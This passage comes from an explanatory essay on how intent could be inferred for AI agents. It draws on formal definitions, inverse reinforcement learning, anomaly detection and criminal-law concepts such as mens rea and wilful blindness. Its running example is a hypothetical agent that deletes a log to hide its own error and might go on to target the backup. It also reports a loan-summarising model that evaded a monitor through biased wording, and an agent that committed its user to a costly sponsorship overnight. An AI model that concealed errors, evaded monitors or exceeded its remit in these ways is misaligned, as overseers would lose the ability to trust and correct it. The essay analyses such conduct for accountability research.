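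Ward and colleagues found that this extra step gives the wrong answer in other cases. They describe an algorithm that recommends videos and earns points when people watch. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the highest possible score whatever the algorithm recommended. The 2018 definition therefore implies that the algorithm intends people to watch when they are asleep, which it can't influence, but not when its recommendations work. Ward and colleagues avoid this by applying the test to outcomes in particular circumstances. They prove that, under their definition, an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes its decision can affect.

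Belief matters in the log example too. A backup kept a copy of the log, so the agent didn't actually hide anything. This doesn't change the calculation, because intent depends on what the agent believed under both definitions. If the agent had known about the backup, deleting the log would have been worth 2 − 3 = −1, and it would have kept the log. The prediction that it would target the backup next also depends on the agent finding out that the backup exists.

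Free space was a side effect even though the agent values it. At a cost of 3, free space alone was not enough to make the agent delete the log, but hiding the error alone was. A different cost can change which outcomes the agent intends. If deleting cost only 1, its net value would be 7. Neither outcome could match that alone (6 for hiding the error, 2 for free space), but both could together (8), so the agent would have intended both. If deleting cost 7, its net value would be only 1, and fixing either outcome would be enough to change the choice, so the agent would again have intended both. The agent's values are the same in all three cases, so the fact that an agent didn't intend an outcome doesn't show that it didn't care about that outcome.

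An agent's intent also depends on which alternatives its action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of somebody who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay. Suppose that deleting any log carries a penalty of 1 and that the agent could have deleted another log of the same size. It intended to free space and hide the error if the alternative was deleting nothing, but only to hide the error if the alternative was deleting the other log. An investigator who asks why the agent deleted a log at all may therefore get a more innocent answer than one who asks why it deleted this particular log.

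Anyone who trusts an agent because of its aims also needs to know what damage it will accept in pursuing them, and even a correct finding about intent can leave that out. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still have started the fire if it were going to be destroyed anyway. (Criminal law sometimes treats such a certain side effect as intended.) Alice can therefore expect that Bob won't seek out her next car to destroy it, but parking near him would still be unwise.

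### Testing intent by changing the situation

Nobody has a list of the values that a real agent attaches to free space and hidden errors. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural definition that doesn't need one. The tester fixes one or more outcomes and checks whether the agent changes what it does. If it does, and the set of fixed outcomes is minimal, the agent intended those outcomes. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the utility-based one if the agent makes the best choice however the tester changes the situation, and switches only when it gains by switching.

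In the CoinRun experiments, for example, the agent trained on default levels ran to the end even when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it and it didn't need to run there to get the coin. So getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running. The agents trained on varied levels no longer ran to the end when the coin was in front of them, which suggests that they had been after the coin.

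Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The ambulance removed the need to send the user for help, so Ward and colleagues take the new answer as evidence that getting help had been GPT-4's aim.

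In one of their trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test has the alarming implication that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user mentioned it, so the added statement changed its beliefs. Or it may have understood all along, and the word "C-4" changed its goals by making it give more weight to avoiding harm.

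The administrator would face the same problem. Telling the agent "nobody will ever see the entry about the customer table" is meant to hold one outcome fixed, but it also draws attention to the entry and hints that somebody is interested in it. Emptying half the disk before rerunning the agent would be a cleaner test, since an agent that was only trying to free space would then have no reason to delete anything.

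### Many goals fit the same behaviour

A deeper obstacle is that many different goals can explain the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer a reward function, a rule that scores each situation by how much the agent wants it, from the behaviour of an agent that acts optimally. They found that a large set of reward functions usually fits. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every way of behaving is then equally good. They suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee the right answer.

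Real agents don't act optimally, which makes matters worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who must work out both what an agent wants and how well it pursues what it wants. They write

π = p(R)

where R is the reward function, p is the planner, which turns wants into behaviour, and π is the policy, a complete account of what the agent does in every situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward.

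Three of their constructions perfectly fit the behaviour of the agent that deleted the log. The agent may want nothing and act by rote, it may want at each moment to do exactly what it does, or it may hate everything it does and always choose what it hates most.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these three explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation of about the same complexity. For example, an agent that wants to hide its error and plans well behaves exactly like an agent that wants to expose the error and plans as badly as possible. No observation of behaviour can distinguish the two, so anyone who tells them apart is relying on an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and note that people must share many of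 them, since they often agree about what other people want.

How much this weakens the case for intent depends on what the administrator wants to know. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about how an AI could learn what humans want in order to satisfy them, and an AI that confuses a person's wishes with their opposite will do terrible things. Their argument also assumes the observer knows the agent's complete policy. An administrator who knew that would already know whether the agent was going to delete the backup, and wouldn't need to know what it truly wanted. The practical difficulty is that the administrator has seen the agent in only a few situations, and explanations that fit all of them may predict different actions in the next one.

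*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observers can identify an agent's reward by watching it pursue that reward in sufficiently different environments. The result assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often, but with some randomness, so it assumes what Armstrong and Mindermann left open, which is how the agent turns wants into actions. This assumption seems reasonable, at least roughly, for an agent that completes thousands of difficult tasks. Nobody would rely in practice on the theory that such an agent is trying to fail at all of them, even though that theory is consistent with the evidence.

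An agent's beliefs still make its goals hard to infer, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026). If an observer already knows the goals, behaviour reveals a lot about the model. The paper describes a proof by Richens, Everitt and Abel that an agent able to pursue a wide range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, which an observer can extract from its policy. For goals that chain n smaller goals together, the error in each extracted probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An investigator who doubts an agent's goals can't rely on this method, because it assumes the goals are known.

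Investigators can also look for evidence inside the agent. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes an English trial judge who told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and see what he had intended. Ashton replies that people can look inside an algorithm. Some algorithms estimate how likely a result is, and investigators may be able to observe that estimate. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies an agent in a simple grid world, where the researchers know the best action at every point. They estimated the agent's beliefs from its activations and its own reports, inferred its preferences from its behaviour, and then altered both its written reasoning and its internal representations. They found a gap between what the agent believed and what it did. If beliefs don't reliably lead to matching actions even in a grid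 world, finding a belief that fits an action won't by itself explain why the agent took it.

An agent may also seem deceptive without aiming to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining even when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit.

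Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. The model might have planned to conceal its bias, or it might have acquired a reflex. They would expect a reflex because the training was so narrow, but they consider the question open. They recommend testing such cases with closely related scenarios, and warn that there may sometimes be no fact about what current language models believe or what their goals are.

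In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a way to measure how far a system has aims. Evaluators would score its behaviour for purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being prompted), persistence over time and coherence, each from 0 to 4, and average the scores. The paper suggests that a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant might score about 3, and that higher scores should bring closer supervision. Nobody has yet validated the test. Even if it worked, it would measure how organised a system's pursuit of its goals was, without identifying the goals. An agent that persistently tidied disks could get the same score as one that persistently hid its errors.

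### Are reasons part of an action's origin?

Provenance and intent may not be entirely separate grounds for trust. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without having done it for that reason. The agent in the running example had a good reason to delete the log, because the administrator wanted space, but it may have deleted the log for some other reason. Davidson argued that a person's reason for acting consists of something they want and a belief that the action will serve it, and that they acted for that reason only if it caused the action.

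If Davidson was right, an agent's intent is part of the history of its action, just as the administrator's request is. The full provenance of the deletion would then include the request, the permission, the files the agent read, whatever happened inside the agent, and finally the command. Ordinary records leave out what happened inside the agent, mainly because it is hard to read. On this view, asking for an action's full provenance includes asking about intent.

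However, a wish and a belief can cause an action without making it intentional. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss Davidson's example of a climber holding a companion on a rope. The climber realises that letting go would save his own life, and the thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. His wish and his belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain this by saying that he had no alternative by then. Davidson thought that the wish must cause the action in the right way, and despaired of spelling out what that way was.

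Agents could go wrong in similar ways. Suppose the entry about the customer table contained a stray character that confused the agent into deleting the file. A careful trace of the agent's computation would correctly identify the entry as the cause of the deletion, but the agent wouldn't have been hiding anything. The counterfactual test gives the right answer here, since the agent would have deleted the file even if the error had been sure to stay hidden. An investigator therefore needs to show both that the incriminating entry influenced the agent and that it did so because of what deleting the file would achieve.

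Elizabeth Anscombe had defended a different view in *Intention* (1957). She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason for acting, not merely a cause. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump poisoned water into a house's tank, which will kill the people inside. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping. If asked why he is pumping, he can answer that he is poisoning the people in the house. His intention lies in how these descriptions fit together as means and ends, and need not be a separate mental event that caused his arm to move. Anscombe also thought that people normally know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves.

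An investigator who followed Anscombe would look less at the agent's activations and more at how its actions fit together. Deleting a log, then deleting the backup, then turning off the alert that would have reported the missing backup makes sense as hiding something but little sense as tidying. The agent's own answer to "Why?" would normally matter too, but agents' accounts of themselves are too unreliable to have the authority Anscombe gave to people's. Davidson's view is probably more useful for a single deletion, where there are few actions to compare. Anscombe's view is a good reason not to expect one suspicious pattern in a network to be the intention, since the pattern would have to connect with what the agent does next.

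Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the idea that reasons are causes, but without trying to name the reason. Christiano proposed it in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. The method tests whether an output arose from its usual internal causes. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and the owner checks on it by camera. Normally the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If somebody sticks a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the picture looks the same but has a different explanation. The hope is to find the explanation for an AI's good behaviour in cases that people trust, then raise an alarm whenever that explanation no longer accounts for its behaviour.

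For the disk agent, developers would first study many ordinary clean-ups. They might find that its choice of file depended on its internal representations of size and age. When it chose the 40-gigabyte log, they would check whether size and age were again enough to produce the choice. If the choice also depended on the entry about the customer table, they would stop the deletion and investigate. They wouldn't need to know beforehand that the agent was hiding an error, or have any theory of what it wanted.

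Finding such explanations in a large network is very hard, so a common shortcut is to compare activations statistically. If x is the list of activations in the new case, and μ and Σ are the average and the covariance (a measure of how the activations vary together) over the trusted cases, the distance

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

is large when the new activations are unusual, allowing for their normal variation. This is easy to compute, but it departs from the original idea. A log in Portuguese might produce unusual activations although the agent chose it for its size, while a bad reason might leave the overall pattern looking ordinary.

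Even the full method works only if the trusted cases deserve that trust. If the agent had been hiding errors throughout the clean-ups that the developers used as their baseline, the aim of hiding errors would count as one of its usual internal causes, and the method would not flag the deletion of the log. The developers would have to choose their baseline carefully, which would require good records.

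## Why criminal law asks for both the act and the state of mind

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove both an actus reus and mens rea. The actus reus is the prohibited conduct, together with any results or circumstances that the offence specifies. Mens rea is the state of mind that the offence requires. Good records of where an action came from mostly help to prove the actus reus.

Suppose a statute makes it a crime to destroy the only record of damage to customers' data, and a human technician deleted the 40-gigabyte log, which had no backup. Sign-in records and camera footage show the technician pressing the key, and nobody disputes it. Deleting the log to hide a mistake would probably be a crime, but deleting it after mixing up two file names probably wouldn't be, though the evidence would look the same. Similarly, Ashton notes that killing someone with direct intent is murder,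 while killing them recklessly is manslaughter, and proving who fired the gun doesn't show which crime they committed.

Even the actus reus has a small mental component. Section 2.01 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted in 1962 and many US states have adapted, requires a voluntary act, or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. Reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep and conduct under hypnosis don't count as voluntary. The Code also defines an act as a "bodily movement", so a legislature that wanted to apply it to AI agents would first have to rewrite that definition.

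Strict liability offences are an exception, because a prosecutor can prove them without showing any particular state of mind. Section 2.05 of the Model Penal Code allows strict liability for minor offences, called "violations", and for offences in other statutes whose drafters plainly meant to impose it. A strict liability conviction generally counts only as a violation. For these offences, a reliable record of who did what is nearly all the prosecutor needs, but the penalty has to be small.

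### Four levels of culpability

Section 2.02 of the Code sets out four levels of culpability. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, its drafters were mainly addressing legislatures, and wanted them to stop using words such as "maliciously" that had no fixed meaning. The technician could fall under any of the four:

| Level | Test for a harmful result | The technician |
|---|---|---|
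| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Deletes the log to get rid of the entry about the damage |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Only wants disk space, but has read the entry and knows it will be lost |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result | Suspects that the log records the damage, and deletes it without looking |
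| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, but isn't | Never wonders what is in the log, although its name is "data errors" |

For recklessness and negligence, the behaviour must also be a gross deviation from what the law expects of people in that situation. A technician who deleted the log to stop a hospital's server from crashing might have had a good enough reason to take the risk.

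Negligence is an odd state of mind to list, since it consists of failing to notice something. Courts compare the person with a reasonable person rather than an average one. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, points out that the average person may occasionally text while driving, but the reasonable person would not.

Proof of a higher level also proves the lower ones. If a statute doesn't mention a level, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. Under these rules, a court often doesn't need to find out what someone was trying to achieve. If the technician had read the entry and knew that no other copy existed, they knowingly destroyed the record, whether they wanted to hide the damage or to free disk space. Their purpose would matter only if the statute specifically required it or a judge considered it in sentencing.

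The same applies to the agent in the running example. The formal definitions of intent in the previous section distinguish an agent that deleted the log to hide its error from one that deleted it to free up space. Under a statute that required only knowledge, an investigator would need to find out whether the agent had read the entry and understood that deleting the log would destroy it. That is still a question about the agent's state of mind, but the file service's record of which files the agent opened would help answer it.

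### Inferring a state of mind

Direct evidence of what somebody was thinking is rare. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court, noted that prosecutors usually establish wilfulness through reasonable inferences from the available facts.

Plans are the easiest evidence to interpret. If the technician had looked up how to make a deleted file unrecoverable and then scheduled the deletion for the night before an audit, few jurors would believe the goal was only to free disk space.

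The likely consequences of an act are also evidence of intent, though courts have disagreed about how much they prove. In 1961, English law held that people intended the natural consequences of their acts, even consequences they hadn't foreseen. Ashton reports that this position didn't last, because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. English juries in murder cases may now infer intention from a side effect only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. In practice, the more obvious a consequence was, the harder it is to believe someone who denies foreseeing it.

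Ignoring a warning can turn negligence into recklessness, because the warning shows that the person knew about the risk. Rane describes an English civil case from 1837 in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly told him that it was a fire hazard, and he said he would chance it. Lawyers cite the case as a classic example of negligence, but under the Model Penal Code his answer would be good evidence of recklessness.

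Concealment was central to *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a civil case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided using an idea from criminal law. SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it was based, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its fryer, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer didn't find the patent, and Pentalpha supplied the fryers to Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB.

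Selling a patented product without permission is infringement regardless of what the seller knows. But SEB also accused Pentalpha of inducing other companies to infringe, and the Court held that inducement requires knowing that those companies' sales infringe a patent. Nobody had direct evidence that Pentalpha knew about the patent before April 1998, when it learned that SEB had sued Sunbeam.

The Court nevertheless upheld the verdict against Pentalpha because the company had been wilfully blind. Wilful blindness requires that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning whether it is true. Pentalpha's chief executive was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually carry no US patent markings, yet the company had copied an overseas model. The majority could see no reason why he hadn't told the lawyer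 about the copying, except to be able to deny knowledge later. They rejected the lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, because it didn't require active efforts to avoid finding out.

Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness isn't knowledge. Someone may believe that their product probably infringes a patent and still conclude that it doesn't. He also doubted that a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is always as bad as one who knowingly helps the client lie. He thought the doctrine was unnecessary because juries can infer actual knowledge from attempts to avoid evidence. The Model Penal Code partly meets his objection. It counts awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it doesn't. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*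 (2011) noted that the majority's ruling might extend to all federal crimes that require knowledge.

Wilful blindness could make an AI agent's records harder to interpret. Suppose an agent suspects that a log describes its mistake and deletes it without opening it. The file service's records would accurately show that the agent had never read the log, and an investigator might take this as a sign of innocence. But if the agent's written reasoning showed that it suspected what the log said, the unopened file would count against it. The agent's principal can be wilfully blind too. A company that suspected its agent of getting results illegally, and turned off the agent's logs to avoid finding out, would be in much the same position as Pentalpha.

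### How a company comes to know something

The Model Penal Code's definition of a "person" includes corporations where relevant. Because a company has no mind, the usual solution is to treat what its employees know and intend at work as what the company knows and intends.

*Bank of New England* went further. American banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a single teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after a grand jury demanded its records. A jury convicted the bank of wilfully failing to report each of the 31.

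The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this allowed the jury to convict it for nothing worse than poor internal communication. The First Circuit disagreed, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work, so a company can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee knew the whole rule.

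However, the judge didn't let the jury combine intentions in the same way. Jurors could find the bank's conduct wilful only if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent. To assess indifference, they could consider how the bank had trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings.

There was plenty of evidence that the bank had ignored warnings. An internal memo from May 1983 required head tellers and branch managers to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed the rule with the two head tellers. Some employees suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". In August 1984, investigators told the branch that his withdrawals were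 reportable. The bank still had time to report the latest one but didn't. The First Circuit allowed the jury to use this later conduct as evidence of the bank's earlier state of mind.

The same jury acquitted both head tellers of helping the bank break the law, and it also acquitted McDonough. The bank was therefore guilty of a wilful crime although no human defendant was, which makes the collective knowledge doctrine uncomfortable. But the teller's testimony about the "good customer" suggests that the jury may not have needed the doctrine. If the jurors believed that one employee knew the rule and ignored it, the ordinary principle was enough to convict the bank.

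People may want to apply the doctrine to teams of AI agents. One agent might know that a log was the only record of an error, and another might delete it knowing only that it was large. Combining what the agents knew seems fair if the company running them is charged with failing to preserve a record, because the company could have made them share information. It would be a poor basis for saying that the team was hiding something, because no single agent both knew about the error and chose to delete the log.

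### Could an AI have mens rea?

An AI system can't currently commit a crime, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out personhood for AI, according to *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026). People who deliberately use an AI to commit a crime are guilty just as if they had used any other tool. The difficult cases are those in which an AI, without being told to, does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Ashton points out that accomplice law doesn't help much here, because it holds people responsible for helping with or encouraging another's crime, and the AI hasn't committed one.

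Any proposal to fill this gap by looking at the AI's state of mind faces an objection from Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*. Courts can look for evidence of a person's intent by questioning them and reading their emails, letters and memos, but a black-box AI can't explain its decisions, which may rest on patterns that humans can't perceive. Bathaee argues that legal tests of intent will therefore rarely work, whether they concern the outcome somebody wanted, their reasons for acting, or the discriminatory intent that a claimant must show before some cases can proceed. He adds that a court can infer little about the AI's developers and users either, because they may have been unable to foresee what it would do.

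Part of this objection is out of date, because today's agents write out reasoning, leave detailed transcripts, and can run again from the same starting point with one fact changed, which no court can arrange for a human defendant. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, also separates three causes of opacity. A court can order a company to disclose how a secret system works, and experts can explain a system that is merely complicated. Only systems that are opaque by nature may need new kinds of explanation, or people may have to accept that nobody can explain some of their decisions.

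But courts have never had direct access to human minds either, so they rely on experience of how people behave. In Bathaee's example, courts treat a defendant's intimidation of a witness as a sign of a guilty conscience. Jurors can draw that inference because they know why people threaten witnesses. They have no comparable experience of agents, which is one reason it was hard to say whether the agent that deleted its pointer file was hiding evidence. Ashton similarly argues that people are good at judging what other people should know, but probably lose that ability when they judge algorithms. This lack of experience seems to be the more lasting part of the black-box problem, because a longer transcript doesn't supply it.

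Another objection is that a finding of mens rea is used to justify blame and punishment, and it isn't clear that either makes sense for an AI. Blame makes sense for somebody who could have understood why an act was wrong and refrained, and the threat of punishment deters only those who care what happens to them. Companies meet these conditions indirectly, because fines cost their owners money and their managers can change how they work. But the copy of the agent that deleted the log may have stopped running when the job ended, and a new copy may have no memory of the deletion. Mukherjee and Chang report critics' worries that an AI "person" couldn't go to prison and might have no money to pay a fine, while the people behind it used it to avoid responsibility.

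#### Ashton's definitions

Ashton builds definitions of intent from criminal law, so that developers can design systems that avoid criminal intent and courts can use an algorithm's intent as evidence about its owner. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action may cause the result, and either aims at the result or had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause it. Means necessary to an intended result also count as intended.

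An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it thinks that the side effect is almost certain to follow from its action, or from success in getting what it wants. The last part covers somebody who plants an unreliable bomb on a plane to claim the insurance. If the bomb works with probability p, then

P(deaths | bomb planted) = p

P(deaths | bomb explodes) = 1

Planting the bomb may be unlikely to kill anyone, but if the plan succeeds, people will almost certainly die, so the bomber obliquely intends the deaths. The Model Penal Code's test of knowledge, read literally, would not cover this case, because the bomber isn't practically certain that planting the bomb will kill anyone. Ashton's definition also differs from the counterfactual definitions in the previous section, under which side effects are never intended.

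One clause in the definition of direct intent looks too broad. Drivers can foresee that driving may cause an accident, and they know that staying at home is less likely to cause one. Read literally, the definition implies that every driver directly intends to have an accident. Ashton defends the clause with the example of someone who fires a gun at a person's head, and says that courts infer aims from such choices. That inference is reasonable when the harm is very likely, but the definition sets no minimum likelihood.

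Ashton answers the black-box objection by arguing that investigators can look inside an algorithm. This works best for systems that explicitly calculate the probability of each outcome. Ashton concedes that some learning systems never do so, and a language model agent doesn't normally keep a list of such probabilities either. Oblique intent is easier to establish, because investigators needn't identify the agent's aim, but they still need evidence of what it foresaw. Ashton also suggests that an algorithm might come to underestimate harm so that it never counts as intending it, which would be a machine version of wilful blindness.

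The objection about blame is weaker against these definitions, since they can help to judge a human owner or restrict a system before release without punishing the AI. Under one of them, Ashton suggests, an AI with fixed behaviour that would commit a crime in some future situation might already be guilty of an attempt on the day its owner deploys it. That result is odd, because English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and switching a system on would rarely seem to qualify.

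#### Goal-directedness as a proxy for intent

Mukherjee and Chang accept that an AI can't have a guilty mind. They propose judging the people who made and used it by examining how it works. They would treat its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for its developers' care. Evidence of its goals would come from the reward function, the training data and similar technical records. For instance, a reward for getting around copyright protections would be evidence that the developer specifically intended infringement. A goal of maximising users' engagement "at all costs" might point to recklessness or negligence if it led to harmful content.

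One reason to consider both the act and the state of mind is to keep blame from falling on whichever human was nearest. After an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. A record of the developers' design choices might have given prosecutors more to consider.

The proposal is about human culpability, so the objection about blame hardly applies to it. It also avoids much of Bathaee's objection, since a court can read a reward function without understanding the network it produced. But the reward function is evidence of what the developers were trying to build. The CoinRun agents were rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level, and the disk-cleaning agent's reward function would probably not mention hiding errors. If the agent had learned to hide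 them anyway, its developers might have been negligent, but the reward function wouldn't show that they or the agent intended it.

Mukherjee and Chang rely on *Bank of New England* to argue that a court can combine many people's contributions into a single intention. The case supports this less than they suggest, because the judge let the jury add up the employees' knowledge but not their purposes. Combining a programmer's reward function with another team's training data could show what a company had reason to know, but proving the company's purpose would take further evidence.

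In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) makes a related argument about civil liability. Kim thinks words such as "autonomous" and "unexplainable" can mislead people about whether existing rules are adequate. In Kim's view, the main difficulty is that many people's choices contribute to a single harm, as they would even if everyone understood the AI perfectly.

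#### Measuring functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari sort systems into levels from 0 to 4 by their average score on the intentionality test described earlier, with level 3 starting at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. At level 3, a contract-drafting assistant might need limits on what it can change by itself and a lawyer's approval for key clauses. Developers could also lower a system's level, for instance by giving it less memory or shortening the plans it can make.

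Since the scores come from behaviour, evaluators don't have to examine a system's internal workings. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that this carries a risk, because a system could behave differently during testing. They don't propose to punish anything, so the objection about blame doesn't arise. But a high score couldn't replace a finding of mens rea, because it would resemble a finding that a defendant can form intentions, and a court needs to know which intention the defendant had.

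#### Punishing the AI itself

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider the most radical option, convicting the AI where no human is criminally responsible. By Ashton's account, they suggest that an AI could show the disregard for other people's legally protected interests that makes someone culpable. It would need to have goals, gather information, form strategies and be aware of what the law requires, and break the law anyway. It would know a fact if it treated that fact as practically certain. They take their idea of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning, and suggest that a court could infer that an AI intended an outcome from actions that make that outcome more likely.

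An agent that writes "the policy forbids this" and then does it would seem to meet much of this description. Bathaee's objection would still apply to an agent that wrote nothing, or whose written reasons didn't match what happened inside it. A court might then be able to convict only the agents that were candid about breaking rules. That would create a bad incentive if developers trained their models to avoid convictions.

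Abbott and Sarch draw on corporate criminal liability and strict liability to argue that punishing AI could be coherent. They think it could deter others and express society's condemnation. The deterrence would presumably work mainly on developers and owners, who would lose money if a court ordered them to destroy a valuable system. But a fine on the company would reach them more directly. Condemnation may matter to victims, and *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) examines the public's desire to punish AI. Satisfying that desire wouldn't make the AI better able to understand the condemnation, and it could distract people from the company that deployed the AI.

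Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI isn't justified. It could have serious drawbacks and would require radical changes to the law, so they prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model without a criminal conviction.

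## The case for judging conduct instead

If courts can't reliably find out what an AI intended, they could judge what it did and what people did to prevent the harm. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose this for AI programs in general. They start from the premise that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do, so a rule that makes liability depend on intention might excuse people who cause harm through an AI.

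Ayres and Balkin see an AI program as a technology that some people use and that affects others, so they think the people behind it should answer for its risks. Someone who uses an AI to act for them would be liable for what it does, much as employers are for their employees. A company could also be liable for training or supervising its AI badly, or for offering the public a program that a reasonable person would know might cause harm. In their view, nobody should owe less care because they used an AI instead of a person. Rane describes a similar result in Canada, where a tribunal held an airline liable for false information its chatbot had given customers.

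Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for the law to consider a person's state of mind is to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone who made online threats understood that they were frightening people. Otherwise, fear of prosecution might deter people from lawful speech. AI programs have no such liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give them the same protection.

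This part of the argument would hold even if agents turned out to have intentions. It is weaker on the liberty of the people around the AI, because a developer who fears being sued over honest errors may build a model that refuses to discuss a politician's real crimes. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect malicious falsehoods about public figures just because readers want them. But the law does protect a human writer's careless mistakes about public figures, and under their proposal an AI developer could be liable for similar mistakes.

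In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue for keeping intention in the law. They cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies, and they list factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. They don't think this requires making AI a legal person.

### Negligence, strict liability and presumed intent

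People are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's analysis, a court would ask whether the developer or deployer had capped the agent's spending or made it confirm large commitments, and whether Heyneman had knowingly let it sign contracts. The court wouldn't need to know what the agent wanted. If both sides were careless, it could divide the loss between them.

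Under strict liability, the amount of care the defendant took doesn't matter. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), courts usually apply it to abnormally dangerous activities and to many claims about defective products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends liability for defective products to software that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026.

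Suppose a fault in a household agent makes it wipe a family's photographs. The family would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the loss, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The court would presume a defect if the agent had obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the manufacturer withheld relevant evidence, though the manufacturer could rebut that presumption. The manufacturer could also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The maker of a neural network might be tempted to use this defence.

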